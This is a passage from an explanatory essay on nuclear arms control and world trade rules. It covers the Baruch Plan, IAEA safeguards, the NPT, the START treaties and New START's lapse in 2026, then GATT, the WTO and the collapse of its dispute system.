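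A better negotiator would still have had to deal with Stalin, who in August 1945 had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection of atomic energy in November 1946, according to Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on cables from his archive. But the concession was probably tactical. A few weeks earlier, one of his delegation's scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

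American support was weak too. Military planners wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army, and many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and uranium needed for a bomb. A government that expects to win an arms race has little reason to make concessions to avoid one. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

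Even if both sides had acted in good faith, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for it to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe count this among the fundamental obstacles, and other scholars have used the same trade-off to explain why arms control in general is rare.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure had more causes than were needed to produce it, and that better policymaking would probably not have prevented it. They think only very different circumstances might have changed the outcome, such as Stalin dying early or the two sides being equally strong. Their evidence comes mostly from the American side, and they caution that this is a single case. Even so, personalities seem the weakest explanation, since replacing Baruch would have left both the Soviet bomb programme and the inspection problem in place.

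### Safeguards, step by step

By the end of 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested nuclear weapons, and international ownership was no longer realistic. President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology and check its use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for several proposals for governing AI, began work in Vienna in 1957. It owns no mines and cannot forbid a country from enriching uranium. It uses accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

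**Declaration.** A government gives the agency a list of its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors check the building against the design, preferably during construction, while they can still see where the pipes go.

**Material accounting.** The operator measures what enters and leaves, and periodically takes stock of what is there. The agency then looks at the difference:

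material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400 and ships 430. The books show 90 kilograms. If the staff find only 88.5, the missing 1.5 kilograms could be due to theft, plutonium stuck in the pipes or a weighing error.

After measuring a container's contents, an inspector seals it, and cameras record the room. If the seal is intact on the next visit, nobody has to measure the contents again.

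Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a nuclear facility's records with the government's reports, count items, measure radiation and send samples to the agency's laboratories. Anything they cannot explain goes to the agency's Board of Governors, which can report a country to the UN Security Council.

The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. It also sets itself a time limit for detecting a diversion, based on how long a government would need to turn the material into a weapon.

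| Material | Significant quantity | Time limit for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

The thresholds for enriched uranium count only the uranium-235 in it. At 90 percent enrichment, about 28 kilograms of uranium contain the threshold amount of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. At 4.5 percent, the threshold is 75 kilograms, which is contained in nearly 1.7 tonnes of uranium. The time limits are meant to keep the detection lag in Fearon's model shorter than the time a cheat needs to gain anything.

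Critics consider the thresholds too generous. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the American government has since said that 4 kilograms can be enough. Large plants pose a harder problem because even a small percentage error in measurement can amount to several bombs' worth of plutonium. A reprocessing plant might separate 8,000 kilograms a year. If the standard error of its annual balance is 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the loss would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or more than 260 kilograms. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, frequent partial balances and the near-constant presence of inspectors at such plants.

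### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

At first, safeguards covered only the plants and material that governments volunteered or had agreed with a supplier to submit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, extended them to all nuclear material in member countries without nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested weapons before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards. In return, members gain a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including these five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice.

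Accounts of this treaty often trace it to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis did make governments more willing to accept limits on nuclear weapons. Within a year, the two governments set up a direct communications link and agreed to ban all but underground nuclear tests. Latin American governments, which had watched the crisis from nearby, signed a treaty in 1967 to keep their region free of nuclear weapons.

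But Ireland had been urging a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons since 1958, and serious agreement on the NPT came only four years after the crisis. The main obstacle was an American plan for a nuclear fleet shared with its European allies. The Soviet Union feared that the fleet would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons, and talks advanced once the United States dropped the plan. China's first test, in 1964, had shown both governments that more countries would keep acquiring nuclear weapons. The crisis probably made them more willing to cooperate, while their shared interest in preventing other countries from getting these weapons gave them something specific to agree on.

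The two superpowers did much of the work of persuading other countries not to build nuclear weapons. They protected allies that might otherwise have wanted bombs, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop weapons work in the 1970s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected that the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while barring everyone else from having them.

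In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason the number is so low, because many countries never wanted a bomb and others relied on an ally's. But the treaty gave governments that preferred not to build nuclear weapons some assurance that their neighbours were not building them either.

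### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the heavy water needed to run it. India had promised both countries that it would use the reactor and heavy water peacefully, but it had not joined the NPT, and the reactor was not under safeguards.

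Seven exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. France took part although it had not joined the NPT. The meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a supplier club whose members agreed to export listed goods, such as reactors and enrichment equipment, only under safeguards. They also promised particular restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. They published their guidelines in 1978.

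The group has no treaty, no inspectors and no penalties. Each government licenses its own exporters, and the group decides by consensus. These arrangements made the group easy to start and its controls easy to evade. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, bought parts from European firms for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Many of the parts were not on any control list at the time. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

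In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear material, apart from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In 2008 it exempted India from that condition at the urging of the United States, which by then valued India as a partner. India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, could now buy from its members without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

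### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the NPT at its start, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, where they found the declared fuel in order. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha. The agency's routine inspections had covered only what Iraq declared, so they missed the government's work on a bomb in other buildings.

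The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Governments that accept it report on activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture, even where no enriched material is present. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice, often 24 hours, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal past enrichment. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary.

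In North Korea the inspectors did find a discrepancy. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions. The agency asked to inspect two waste sites. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT.

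A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's reactor in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after Washington accused the country of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them, a use of the veto that Baruch had worried about.

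Later reforms improved detection by making more use of satellite images and information from other governments. NPT members have discussed making withdrawal harder but have not agreed on how. Good verification also does not restrain powerful states. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme, but the United States invaded that month. Searches after the invasion found no active programme.

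### Ceilings on missiles and warheads

Two of the obstacles of 1946 had shrunk by the time the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their own arsenals. Their forces were by then roughly equal, and satellites let each side observe the other's bases without sending inspectors.

The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in Moscow in May 1972. One treaty restricted defences against missiles, so that neither side would need more missiles to overcome them. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers (silos on land and tubes on submarines). Satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction, and both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to detect.

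Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the agreement did not limit warheads. Both sides then competed by fitting several to each missile, as naval powers had competed after 1922 by building cruisers, whose numbers were also not limited.

SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with part of this problem through a counting rule. Once a government had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted towards a special limit. The US Senate did not approve the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both sides broadly observed it for several years.

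A 1987 treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles introduced on-site inspection, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, also included it in 1991. START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so the largest Soviet missile counted as ten however many it carried. Good Authority's *Good to Know*, an explainer by political scientists, credits the treaty with removing about 80 percent of the strategic weapons that then existed, although the end of the Cold War would have led both governments to retire many of them anyway. START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it never took effect.

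| Agreement | What counted | Ceiling | Main checks | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | At most 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet | Satellites | 1972 to 1977 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 each, later 2,250 | Satellites and counting rules | Never |
| START I, 1991 | Missiles, bombers and assigned warheads | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each | Satellites, data exchange, inspections | 1994 to 2009 |
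| New START, 2010 | Missiles, bombers, launchers and warheads | Three limits | Satellites, data exchange, inspections | 2011 to 2026 |

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. The last limit kept either government from holding a large reserve of launchers that it could load quickly.

Inspectors now counted actual warheads. At a missile base they picked a missile, and the hosts opened its nose, keeping the warheads covered to hide their design. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the number with the declaration. Each side could make 18 visits a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?*, the negotiators even specified that inspectors could bring two rolls of adhesive tape. A joint commission dealt with disputes.

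The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry many more. A country with 1,490 warheads on its missiles and 60 bombers would have declared 1,550, when the bombers could have added hundreds of warheads to that total. The treaty also left out shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had far more than the United States.

### How New START lapsed

New START had an initial term of ten years from 5 February 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five years. Presidents Biden and Putin extended it for the full five years in 2021. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation and ended its exchange of data. He demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that future talks include Britain and France.

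The limits still largely held. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites American government reports, based on satellites and other intelligence, that found no large-scale Russian excess, although Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Both governments had built their long-term weapons plans around the limits, so they had little to gain from a quick breach. We can learn less from this about how long unchecked limits would last once those plans changed.

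In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits, without verification, for one year after it expired. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but did not act on it. By January 2026 he was saying "if it expires, it expires". The treaty lapsed on 5 February, and he called for a new, modernised one.

American officials gave reasons that went beyond the text of the offer. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, said that a new agreement had to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including novel types, and address China's growing stockpile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Some experts also saw no use in limits that inspectors could not check. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, favoured a modest increase in warheads because China's expansion was giving the United States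 more targets to cover. Russia's envoy in Geneva told the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), that Washington wanted to be free to use its spare nuclear capacity.

Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START for the United States, thought the offer worth taking. She told the Senate that without limits the United States might have to respond to China's build-up while Russia rapidly loaded more warheads onto its missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' estimates support her concern, since they suggest that both countries could nearly double their deployed warheads if they loaded all they could. The United States could load its bombers within days or weeks, but fully loading its submarines would take many months. However, an unverified one-year promise would have done little to stop a government that had decided to expand.

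Losing information may matter as much as losing the limits. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START talks, expects that without inspections the ranges in intelligence estimates will widen and commanders will ask for more weapons to cover the uncertainty. The promise not to interfere with satellites also lapsed with the treaty, so a fault in an early-warning satellite could look more like the start of an attack.

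An informal arrangement may have survived for a time. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but a senior American official said later in February that he knew of no such deal. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

### China's refusal and the state of talks

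China had roughly 600 warheads in early 2025, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one. China argues that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first, and points to its own policy of never being the first to use nuclear weapons. On the day New START expired, its foreign ministry repeated that China would not join disarmament talks for the time being.

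Any ceiling would raise the question of ratios that divided the naval powers in 1921. A freeze would lock in China's inferiority, as the 60 percent ratio did Japan's, and equal limits at American levels would permit the Chinese build-up that Washington wants to stop. The United States has also not made clear what it would give up in return. China broke off an earlier round of nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, so it links such talks to wider disputes, as Russia links them to Ukraine.

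Trump pressed for three-way talks during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026. The Kremlin's spokesman called Russian-American talks "long overdue", according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, as Reuters reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

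Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for nuclear reductions. In the group's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he called the result "woefully insufficient" and pointed out that the same three governments, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement in 2022. In December 2026 the United States was not negotiating nuclear limits with either Russia or China.

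The NPT remains in force, but its members are struggling to agree on how to carry it out. Their review conference in New York, from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed result. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent shortly before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That stockpile contained some 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. In February 2026 the Arms Control Association was still urging Iran to let inspectors return to its most important sites (*The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026).

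Goodman argues that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, which also caused the meetings of 2015 and 2022 to fail. But the divisions extend beyond Iran. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found that members remained divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty's original bargain. The treaty still obliges the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and since February the two largest have had no treaty limits to cite as evidence of progress.

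## World trade rules, 1947 to 2026

In October 1947, less than a year after the United Nations commission voted on the Baruch Plan, the United States and 22 other countries concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). It cut tariffs and set common rules for trade in goods. The negotiators expected a larger body, the International Trade Organization (ITO), to take over within a few years, but it was never created. GATT remained the main framework for world trade until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995.

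### Why the United States wanted an agreement

In 1945 the U.S. House committee that handles tariff bills wrote that the country had rejected liberal trade policies after the First World War "with disastrous consequences known to all". Douglas Irwin (2017), in *Creating a Multilateral Trading System, 1943-1950*, finds this memory of the interwar years throughout the official debate. Lower tariffs also threatened unusually few American producers, because the war had destroyed so much foreign industry that imports stayed at 2 to 3 percent of national income. Exporters were selling about a third of the country's wheat and machine tools abroad, and European customers needed to earn dollars to keep buying.

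The Cold War added urgency. In mid-1947 the Central Intelligence Agency said the greatest danger to American security was economic collapse in Western Europe, followed by communists taking power there.

Despite its dominance, the United States failed to achieve its main aim, which was to end the trade preferences that Britain and its dominions had agreed at Ottawa in 1932. Britain depended on American loans but still refused to give up the preferences. Will Clayton, who led the American side at the talks in Geneva, recommended going ahead without Britain. President Truman overruled him, fearing that a breakdown would weaken Britain and help the Soviet Union. Britain kept its preferences unchanged on 70 percent of its exports to the Commonwealth. According to Toye's *The International Trade Organization*, the idea of negotiating among many countries at once also owed much to British officials,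 especially the economist James Meade.

### An agreement Congress did not have to ratify

When Congress renewed the 1934 act in 1945, it let the president cut tariffs by up to half from the rates then in force, still without a separate vote on each agreement. An amendment to remove this new authority failed in the House by 197 votes to 174, so twelve members could have stopped the Geneva talks by switching their votes.

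The negotiators kept GATT within these powers, and Truman put it into effect by executive order. The countries that joined were called "contracting parties" because there was no organisation for them to be members of. They applied the agreement provisionally, and its provisions bound them only where consistent with their existing national laws, as *From GATT to WTO* explains.

Canada had suggested starting with a small group of major traders, since a conference of every country would probably weaken the commitments. The group's talks nearly failed over wool. While the delegates were in Geneva, Congress, which the Republicans had won in November 1946, passed a bill to restrict wool imports. Australia threatened to leave and take other Commonwealth countries with it. Truman vetoed the bill and offered to cut the wool duty by a quarter.

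Republicans could have made the talks much harder, even though they could not have overridden a veto to take away Truman's powers. The Republican senators Arthur Vandenberg and Eugene Millikin let the conference proceed in return for an escape clause, which allowed the United States to withdraw a tariff cut if the resulting imports seriously injured an American industry. GATT adopted similar language for all its members.

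### Why the ITO died

The ITO's charter came out of a conference in Havana from November 1947 to March 1948. Most of the 56 countries present considered themselves underdeveloped, and delegates proposed about 800 amendments. Latin American governments, many of which had not been at Geneva, wanted freedom to use import quotas to build up their industries. The Americans conceded much of this to get a text that 53 countries would sign.

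| | GATT | ITO charter |
|---|---|---|
| **Subjects** | Tariffs and other barriers to trade in goods | Also employment, investment, cartels, commodity agreements and development |
| **First participants** | 23 | 53 signatories |
| **American approval** | Executive order | Vote in Congress |
| **Disputes** | Largely voluntary settlement | Possible referral to the International Court of Justice |
| **Outcome** | In force from 1948 | Abandoned by the United States in December 1950 |

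Concessions made to win votes for the ITO charter in Havana reduced its support in Washington. Protectionists thought that the ITO would infringe American sovereignty and let in more imports. Business groups that had supported the tariff programme thought that the charter allowed too many quotas and too much state planning. Toye accepts the older view that this "unholy alliance" defeated the charter, and adds that the charter was difficult to defend publicly. Clair Wilcox, Clayton's deputy, privately told advisers that it restrained other countries while leaving the United States free to do everything it intended. He could not say this publicly because the other signatories still had to ratify the charter.

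Truman sent the ITO charter to Congress in April 1949, after its main champions had left the State Department. The Korean War then took up congressional time, and officials feared that a fight over the charter would endanger the next renewal of the tariff act. Other governments had been waiting for the United States, so the project ended when it withdrew.

The ITO might have attracted more poor countries than GATT, which came to be seen as a rich men's club. But the ITO's charter had 106 articles and exceptions for almost every objection, so it might have done very little to restrain governments.

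### How the tariff bargain works

A GATT negotiation starts with a request from a principal supplier, the country that sells the most of a product to a given market. In an example with invented numbers, the United States imports $100 million of whisky a year, $80 million of it from Britain, and charges a 40 percent duty. Britain asks the United States to cut the duty to 20 percent and offers to cut its own duty on American machinery in return.

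The United States then binds its whisky duty at 20 percent, meaning it promises never to charge more. It may charge less, as many governments do. *The Design of Trade Agreements* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2016) calls the gap between the ceiling and the actual duty "overhang".

Most-favoured-nation treatment extends the tariff cut to every other participant, so Canadian and Irish distillers also pay 20 percent. Canada and Ireland have given nothing in return, which was the weakness of the clause in the nineteenth century. Bargaining with the principal supplier, here Britain, limits the problem because Britain gets most of the benefit and so has reason to offer concessions in return.

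If the United States later wants a 30 percent duty, it has to negotiate with its main suppliers and offer cuts on other goods. If they cannot agree, Britain may withdraw concessions of similar value, for instance by raising its duty on American machinery. As with the penal duty on subsidised sugar, the response is limited and the rest of the agreement stays in force.

At Geneva the 23 countries made 123 such bilateral agreements, covering 45,000 tariff items and about half of world trade. The United States cut its average tariff by 21 percent. Inflation cut it by more, because about two-thirds of American duties were fixed sums. A duty of 10 cents on a good that costs 30 cents is 33 percent, but if the price rises to 42 cents, the same duty is 24 percent. The average American tariff fell from 33 percent in 1944 to 13 percent by 1950. Irwin attributes about two-thirds of that fall, which Congress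 did nothing to reverse, to higher import prices.

### Shifting costs onto other countries

Economists have long argued that tariffs usually harm the country that imposes them. Bagwell and Staiger (2000), in *GATT-Think*, argue that a government may still need another country's promise before cutting its own tariffs, because a large country can make foreigners pay part of its tariff. When the tariff reduces the country's imports of a good, the world price falls, and foreign exporters earn less on everything they still sell.

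Suppose a large country demands 100 − p units of imported steel when its domestic price is p, and foreign mills supply w units when they receive a price of w. Under free trade, both prices are 50 and the country imports 50 units. With a tariff of 20 per unit, the domestic price rises to 60, the foreign mills receive 40, and imports fall to 40 units.

The government collects 20 on each of 40 units, or 800. Half comes from domestic buyers, who pay 10 more per unit, and half from foreign mills, which receive 10 less. The importing country gains the 400 that foreign mills pay and loses ½ × 10 × 10 = 50 because some worthwhile purchases no longer happen, for a net gain of 350. The exporting country loses 400 + 50 = 450.

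Now suppose the exporting country is equally large and buys another good, such as wheat, from the first country on the same terms. Each payoff is a gain or loss relative to free trade, with country A's listed first.

| | B keeps free trade | B imposes a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps free trade** | 0, 0 | −450, 350 |
| **A imposes a tariff** | 350, −450 | −100, −100 |

This is the prisoners' dilemma of the two oil exporters again, and it leaves both countries 100 worse off than under free trade.

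*An Economic Theory of GATT* (Staiger and Bagwell, 1999) sets out a fuller theory, in which governments may also care about protecting particular industries. The theory relies heavily on the principle of reciprocity. If two countries cut tariffs so that each one's imports and exports rise by equal values, world prices don't change. Neither government then gains or loses through prices, so each can judge a tariff cut by its effects at home. Equal treatment of all suppliers keeps a later deal with a third country from undoing that balance.

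A rival explanation is that governments use trade agreements to resist lobbies at home. Irwin describes a New York congressman who voted against the tariff programme because fifty workers at a birdcage factory had written to him. Thousands of dockworkers in his district depended on trade, but they had not written. American officials in 1947 talked about jobs, dollars and communism, and rarely mentioned world prices. Bagwell and Staiger's theory therefore explains the design of the rules better than the motives of the people who wrote them. It still implies that a large country can gain from raising tariffs if it expects others not to retaliate.

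### Did GATT increase trade?

World trade grew rapidly after 1948, but it might have done so without the GATT. In *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?*, Rose (2004) examined data on 175 countries over more than fifty years and found little evidence that GATT or WTO members traded differently from outsiders.

Rose used a "gravity" model, in which trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. In simplified form,

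ln(trade) = a + b·ln(GDP₁ × GDP₂) − c·ln(distance) + g·(both are members) + other factors.

The number g measures the effect of membership, and e^g − 1 converts it into a percentage. In Rose's working paper of the same title (2002), the main estimate of g was −0.04, with a standard error of 0.05, so it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without economic size and distance in the equation, pairs of members appeared to trade about three and a half times as much as pairs of outsiders. Almost all of that difference disappeared once Rose accounted for members' tendency to be the kind of countries that trade a lot. The average of 80 estimates using different samples and methods was 0.05. Exceptions included a gain of about 60 percent among industrial countries.

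Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007) replied in *Institutions in International Relations* that Rose had wrongly counted many countries as outsiders to GATT. Colonies often received GATT's benefits through the governments that ruled them, and many kept those benefits for years after independence without formally joining. Japan and others took part provisionally before they became members.

A rough calculation shows how much this misclassification could matter. Suppose that pairs of true outsiders trade 100, pairs of informal participants 156 and pairs of formal members 141, in line with the percentages that Goldstein and colleagues later estimated. If half the supposed outsider pairs are really informal participants, the supposed outsiders average 128, and formal members seem to trade only 10 percent more than outsiders instead of 41 percent more.

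Goldstein and colleagues counted everyone who had rights and duties under GATT, not just formal members, and compared each pair's trade with its own level in other years. They used about 380,000 observations from 1946 to 2004, including two years before GATT took effect. The estimated effect on trade was 43 percent, compared with about 7 percent when they counted only formal members. It fell from 136 percent in the first two years to about 11 percent by 2000, when few countries remained outside for comparison.

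The correction is persuasive, but the early figure is probably too high as a measure of GATT's own effect. European governments were still rationing dollars, which kept out many American goods regardless of tariffs, and their countries were recovering from the war with American aid. The model's results also depend on how researchers use it. Rose was reassured to find that special tariff cuts for poor countries more than doubled trade, but Goldstein and colleagues found that the same cuts slightly reduced it.

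Both studies may also miss benefits that non-members shared. The United States gave many non-members the same lower tariffs under older treaties, and Goldstein and colleagues found more trade even where only one country in a pair took part. Rose acknowledged that GATT might have freed trade for members and non-members alike, which no comparison between the two groups could reveal.

### The dispute system of 1995

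Under GATT a panel of experts could rule on a complaint, but the ruling took effect only if every party accepted it, including the loser. The parties authorised retaliation only once. In 1952 they allowed the Netherlands to limit imports of American flour in response to American dairy quotas, but the Dutch never used the permission.

The WTO reversed the rule in 1995, so that a panel's ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The loser could appeal to an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. A government that failed to comply faced retaliation equal in value to the trade it had harmed.

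The threat of retaliation worked against the United States in 2003. President George W. Bush raised steel tariffs in March 2002, and the Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003. The European Union was ready to put duties on about $2.2 billion worth of American goods, and Bush withdrew the tariffs in December.

American steel producers nevertheless had about twenty months of protection, because the WTO does not award damages for the period before a ruling. Everyone knew about the tariffs from the first day, so the lag in Fearon's model came almost entirely from the slow response.

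How well retaliation works also depends on the size of the retaliating country's economy. Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate for 21 million dollars a year, but the United States kept its restrictions.

### The security exception

Article 21 of GATT lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in matters such as nuclear material, arms and emergencies in international relations. For decades governments rarely relied on it, partly because they feared others would copy them. Sweden tested the article's limits in 1975 when it restricted shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war.

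The United States holds that each government alone decides when the national security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected this view in 2019, in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit. It held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists, although the government has wide discretion over how to respond. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly qualified as an emergency.

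In 2018 the first Trump administration put duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, citing national security, and applied them even to goods from allies. WTO panels ruled in December 2022 that no emergency justified the duties. The Biden administration rejected the rulings and kept the duties. When China complained about US controls on chip exports, the administration also replied that the WTO could not review security matters.

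If governments may decide for themselves what counts as a security measure, they can justify any tariff as one. But a panel that overrules a large country on its own security risks driving it to ignore the whole system. The drafters of 1947 left this conflict unresolved, which mattered little while governments used the security exception sparingly.

### How enforcement broke down

American administrations of both parties complained that the Appellate Body was creating obligations that governments had never accepted, especially by limiting duties against unfairly cheap imports. WTO members appoint its judges by consensus, so one country can block every appointment, as the United States did from 2017. In December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear a case, and that judge's term ended in November 2020.

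A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no judges, and the ruling never takes effect. The United States did this with the steel rulings, and Indonesia did the same after losing a case to the European Union over its ban on nickel ore exports. More than fifty members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead, but the United States and India have not.

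In April 2025 President Trump announced duties of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every country, with higher rates for many of them. The duties exceeded the ceilings that the United States had promised, and charging countries different rates broke the most-favoured-nation rule. China retaliated, and within days the two countries' duties on each other had passed 100 percent. In May they agreed to cut them. The European Union prepared countermeasures but accepted a deal that put a 15 percent duty on most of its exports to the United States and removed its own duties on American industrial goods.

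The main legal check on these tariffs came from the US Supreme Court, which ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind them did not authorise them. Trump replaced them with a temporary duty on most imports under another law, and separate duties on steel, cars and other goods remained.

### Yaoundé and the reform talks

WTO trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Since 1998, members had repeatedly renewed a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded books and possibly streamed films. The United States wanted to make the ban permanent, but several developing countries wanted to keep the option of taxing such trade. A compromise draft offered extensions of four to six years, according to *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* by IISD, a Canadian-based policy institute. Ministers could not agree, and the ban lapsed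 at the end of the month. Their largely settled plan for reforming the WTO depended on the same deal, so it went back to diplomats in Geneva.

Meanwhile, 66 members decided to bring an agreement on electronic commerce into force among themselves. They still want to make it part of the WTO's treaties, but that requires the consent of every WTO member. In Yaoundé, 129 members supported a separate agreement on investment, and only India was still blocking its adoption.

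Smaller groups can move ahead in this way, as the 23 countries did in 1947, but other members may object to their using the WTO to do so. In October 2026 the United States criticised the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, for accepting the deposit of the electronic commerce agreement, and the European Union defended her right to accept it (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026).

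The reform talks cover decision-making, basic principles such as equal treatment, the needs of developing countries, and subsidies and other forms of unfair competition. WTO (2026) reported a shift towards more substantive discussion in October, although members were still debating how to organise the talks. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) was more sceptical, suggesting that members were keeping the talks going until politics allowed real progress. Talks on restoring the dispute system are separate. In September members agreed that they needed to relearn that system's history.

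Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, asked whether members were optimistic and answered, "If I'm honest, not really" (Trade β Blog, *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus*, 2026). On 30 November, Okonjo-Iweala told members that progress was still too slow and urged them to restore momentum in 2027 (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026). Ministers are due to meet again in 2028.

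### What holds without the founder

In 2025 Okonjo-Iweala estimated that 72 percent of world goods trade still took place on most-favoured-nation terms, down from about 80 percent. Some of the rest also complied with the rules, since GATT has always allowed free-trade areas whose members charge one another lower duties.

The United States buys only about 13 percent of the world's imports, and some of those already entered under special terms. A fall of eight percentage points is therefore roughly what American tariffs could have caused on their own. Most other governments seem to have kept charging one another the same duties. They have reasons to do so even without a judge, because higher tariffs would raise costs for their own manufacturers and invite retaliation from partners of similar size.

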